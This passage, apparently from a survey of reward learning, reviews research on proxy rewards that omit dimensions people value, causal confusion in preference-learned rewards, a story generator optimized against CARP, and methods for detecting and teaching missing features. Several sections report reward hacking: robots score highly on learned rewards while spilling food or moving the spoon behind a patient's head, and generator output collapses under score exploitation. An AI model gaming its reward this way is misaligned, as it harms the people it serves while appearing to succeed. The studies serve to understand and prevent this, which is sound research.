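So far the robot has chosen among a few stored motions. A stronger optimizer can search for behaviors unlike anything in the training data. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when such an optimizer pursues a reward that leaves out some of what people value.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. A shared constraint prevents all the attributes from rising at once. The robot maximizes a proxy reward that rises with each of J of these attributes and ignores the rest. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and increase the proxy reward.

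Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with little of these two and takes equally from the other two:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
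|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| end | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises and then falls below its starting value. In an early test, the proxy would have seemed to work well.

The main theorem is that utility ends up below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either impossible or undesirable, which follows from diminishing returns and some technical assumptions. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The result then holds for every choice of omitted attributes and every optimization method.

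For a feedback embedding, the assumption to check is that the dimensions share a constraint, so that gaining on one means losing on another. In the eight-motion example, the robot can keep the mug level without moving more slowly or closer to the laptop, so pursuing speed and distance gives it no reason to tilt the mug. It would have a reason if tilting its arm let it take a route farther from the laptop. The assumption is more plausible for a story of fixed length, where imagery leaves less room for plot or dialogue.

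Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work, under the added assumptions that utility is concave and the constraint convex:

1. The robot holds every omitted attribute constant. Gains in a suitable proxy are then gains in utility, but the robot needs some way to protect attributes that nobody has listed.
2. A person regularly updates the proxy. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, so that omitted attributes fall only to pay for gains in listed ones. The person lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility per unit of resource. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, and at 5 each all four attributes are equally sensitive, so the person should stop. Each step has to be small enough for the person to react in time.
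3. The robot does both, and each update trades the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one. The process then reaches the best possible state.

The second and third remedies require a way to add attributes. A user of a feedback embedding can comment at every step, but a comment about tilt can't update the reward if the embedding doesn't represent tilt.

### Robots trained on choices

These results concern an idealized robot. Tien, He and colleagues tested learned rewards in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They generated trajectories of varying quality by adding noise to an expert robot's actions, and used a known true reward to decide which of two trajectories was better. For each task, they trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons, tested it on pairs from a separate set of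 trajectories, and then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test choices | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the robot that did badly earned a higher learned reward than the one trained on the true reward, so the optimization had worked. The reward network had every feature it needed but relied on patterns specific to the training data. Most feeding trajectories approached the mouth from the front, for example, so the network learned to reward a low signed difference in position instead of a short distance. The robot could then score higher by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

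A further experiment removed a dimension from the feeding task. A robot trained on a learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe everything the choices depended on, but only 4.0% of the time when the team hid the information about the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations still succeeded 99.0% of the time. The robot could therefore feed someone without observing the food, but the reward network couldn't learn what the choices depended on without that information.

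The network misplaced credit much as the omitted-variable formula predicts. It gave more weight to part of the distance between spoon and mouth, which matters, but also to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, which don't. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food.

A model can fail to use a dimension even when its inputs contain the necessary information. For scratching, the network already received the contact position and force that define a scratch. Neither more data nor a larger network helped, but performance rose sharply when the team added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. An embedding could fail in the same way if it contains tilt only as a complicated combination of its numbers.

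The choices came from a formula, so the study doesn't show how often people's choices cause such failures. But high accuracy on held-out choices can't rule them out, since some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to robots that performed worse than those from networks with 98.5%.

The later paper *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) focuses on the confusion between causes and correlates in rewards learned from a fixed set of choices. It compares the problem to a video game in which the coin was always on the right, so AI players learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The 2026 method of Hwang and colleagues, which asks users for reasons, is also meant to separate causes from correlates. Neither approach can supply information that the reward model never receives, which Tien and colleagues described as an open problem.

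### Stories written to please CARP

In 2022, Castricato and colleagues optimized a story generator directly against a feedback embedding. They trained a 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to produce text that CARP scored as similar to a target such as "imagery". The generator continued the opening of a story for up to 60 tokens. Its reward was CARP's similarity score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original style.

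For some targets, the generator exploited the scores and its output collapsed, while for others it learned nothing. The team attributes this to CARP giving many passages middling scores, so that the reward hardly distinguishes a good continuation from a bad one. The targets may therefore have been weakly represented in CARP's space rather than absent.

To strengthen the signal, the researchers picked six topics whose critiques formed well-separated clusters. They tuned CARP to sort passages into these topics, using 1,000 examples per topic. They also tuned a version to tell whether a story's main character is good, neutral or evil. Twenty-five people then each read 44 generated passages and picked the target they thought each passage was written for.

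| Generator | Topic identified | Character type identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 steered word by word (GeDi) | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters, given a prompt | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 trained with original CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 trained with tuned CARP | 61.5% | 67.5% |

The last column is nearly a test of whether a missing dimension can be restored, because the critiques that CARP learned from don't address characters' morality. To fill this gap, the team had a language model write and label 17,157 short stories, and needed only 1,000 of them per label. Identification rose by 16.9 points, twice the rise for topics. The readers judged newly generated stories, so the improvement extends beyond the training examples.

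It's less clear what the repair restored. The tuning started from CARP, which may already have encoded some morality from its underlying language model. The team also notes that stories about good characters often center on family, so the generator could have used family as a substitute for morality.

The readers identified targets but didn't rate the stories, so the study couldn't detect whether quality had suffered. In preliminary experiments, the researchers had noticed that the model often confused extreme violence with humor, so a user who asked for a funnier story might have received a more violent one. The study couldn't detect this fault either, because humor wasn't among the six topics.

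Today's language models follow such requests far better than GPT-NeoX did, so the comparison with it has little bearing on them. Using similarity scores as rewards has remained difficult for longer. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to reward simulated robots that had a written task description. Two of them based the reward on the similarity between the description and the robot's camera images, measured in an existing embedding from either CLIP or a similar model for video. The paper's own method used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate stretches of behavior and trained a reward model on the ratings.

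The ratings method did best on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks. Robots trained on similarity scores learned something, but their success rates often went up and down during training, which Luu and colleagues attribute to noise in the scores. Each result averages only three runs, and the experiment doesn't separate noise from missing dimensions. The CLIP version was certainly missing some dimensions, though, because it scored one image at a time, and a single image can't show how fast an arm is moving.

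### Noticing that something is missing

Before anyone can restore a dimension, someone has to notice that it's missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a method for detecting this from a person's input. The robot assumes that people tend to choose behaviors they value highly:

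P(x) = exp(β θ · φ(x)) / Σ exp(β θ · φ(x′))

Here φ(x) lists the known features of behavior x, θ is a set of weights of length 1, and the sum runs over all possible behaviors x′. The number β measures how consistently the person's input follows the weights. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the weights. If the best β is low for every θ, no combination of known features explains the input.

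They illustrate this with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table and has features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table led to the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less steady demonstration of the same preference also led to the right weights, but with a somewhat lower β. When the demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, for which the arm had no feature, the estimate was spread over all possible weights at the lowest β.

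One demonstration may not be enough to reveal a missing feature. Suppose a robot has features for slowness and distance, and a user who cares only about levelness guides it through motion 1 (slow, far, level). Positive weights on slowness and distance explain this motion very well, so β is high and the robot doesn't detect that a feature is missing. If the user then demonstrates level motions at the other three combinations of speed and distance, slow and fast cancel out, as do near and far, and the best β is 0. With a feature for levelness, a single weight would explain all four demonstrations.

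Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to be worse for richer sets of features because they can explain more of the input by accident. They tested only small sets. The calculation also requires a sum over all possible behaviors, which they approximated with 1,500 sampled trajectories.

A low β can come from a missing dimension or from an erratic user. Researchers can distinguish them by having the person correct the same motion twice. If the corrections agree and β is still low, a missing dimension is the more likely explanation.

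The robot can respond to a low β by asking the person for clarification or by ignoring the correction. Ignoring it keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, for example slowing down when the person was correcting its tilt. But a system that always ignored such corrections would discard the best evidence of which dimensions it is missing.

### Teaching one feature at a time

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses a low β as the signal to ask a person to teach the missing feature. The person gives the robot a few feature traces by guiding its arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away, in different directions and from different heights.

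Each trace provides many comparisons, because every state in it should have more of the feature than the states after it. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. The program also treats all traces as starting at about the same value and ending at about the same value. It trains a small neural network on these comparisons, adds the network's output to the list of features, and uses the original correction to estimate the new feature's weight.

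The team taught a real robot arm six features, including whether a coffee cup is upright, which corresponds to levelness. They tested each learned feature on 10,000 positions from across the arm's reach, many far from the traces. With ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the true ones. The most complex feature, which penalized passing between two objects, was only roughly right.

The team also checked whether the repaired reward led to better behavior. In three tasks, each with one unknown feature, they planned trajectories between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. Trajectories planned with the taught feature scored higher on the true reward than those from a neural network that had learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The upright cup was not one of the three unknown features, so the team tested it only by itself, not as a repair to a reward.

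When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the designers gave it only one or the other. This meant they had to know which input was relevant to the dimension being learned. It is easy to see that whether a cup is upright depends on its orientation, but hard to say which inputs determine whether a movement "looks careless".

Twelve users new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were far closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues didn't test whether people can identify and teach a feature they know only implicitly, and they expect abstract features such as comfort to be difficult.

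*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to let a person teach every feature separately before the robot learns to combine them. Teaching many features takes time, so the order matters. Haug and colleagues suggest always teaching the feature that lowers the teaching risk the most. A robot that knows none of the mug features has a risk of 1. Teaching levelness alone lowers it to 0.6, slowness alone to 0.88 and distance alone to 0.93. In their grids, with 70 teachable features, this rule did clearly better than a random order. It did nearly as well as simulating every possible lesson and took far less computing time.

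Adding a feature is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs the effort of teaching it and the risk that it is irrelevant. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that better-structured representations match people's more closely but always take more human effort. They propose scoring a robot's representation by how well a linear map can recover the person's representation from it, minus a penalty λ for each dimension. For the eight mug motions, the embedding without tilt has a squared error of 1 per motion, or 8 in total. Adding tilt removes this error, so it improves the score if λ is below 8. If people's representation of the task doesn't include the side on which the robot passes the lamp, adding that side incurs the same penalty and removes no error.

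Adding a coordinate for levelness to a feedback embedding repairs only the trajectory side, so the language encoder also needs comments that match the new coordinate. The traces could help, since each one shows the arm moving from more of a feature to less. If the person describes that change in a few different ways, each description can be paired with its trace to train the language encoder as well.

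### Retraining the whole embedding

Teaching features one by one requires someone to know what is missing, whereas retraining on similarity judgments only requires people to choose the odd one out. SIRL used 1,000 of these judgments for a simulated robot arm, although its participants knew which two features to consider. The largest tests of this approach have used image models.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes AligNet, a method in which a teacher model learns from people's odd-one-out choices about everyday objects, and other image models then learn from the teacher. The researchers tested the retrained models on new human judgments at three levels of abstraction. Agreement with people improved at every level, most of all for broad distinctions between kinds of things.

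People agreed with one another 89.21% of the time. On one of the three levels, the retrained models agreed with people's choices more often than that. This is possible because the majority's choice counted as the right answer, and a model can match the majority more often than individual people do.

The gain for fine distinctions was smaller than for broad ones. The researchers were surprised to see any gain, since the human choices used in training reflected mainly broad categories. Motions with the same mug differ in fine details, so a robot embedding would probably need judgments about closely related motions. Collecting judgments also takes considerable effort. The human choices about everyday objects now number in the millions, although many models can learn from the same collection.

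If an embedding captures a dimension weakly rather than missing it entirely, it may be enough to train a small module on the text encoder's output without changing the encoder. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026) do this in *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation*. General-purpose embeddings can place a complaint about a seller very near one about a courier, because the two use almost the same words. The module learns from labeled examples to enlarge such differences. It outperformed the original embeddings at detecting toxic comments, classifying emotions and predicting review ratings. On the first two tasks, simpler ways of training on the same labels did about as well, so the labels probably matter more than the module's design.

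Similarity judgments can restore tilt only if people use tilt to make them. Researchers can encourage this by showing people trios with two recordings of motion 7 and one of motion 8, where tilt is the only systematic difference. If people consistently pick motion 8 as the odd one out, the judgments contain the information needed to restore tilt to the embedding. Retraining moves every point in the space, so researchers should then repeat the minimal-pair tests for speed and distance as well as tilt, using motions and desks that didn't appear in any of the trios.
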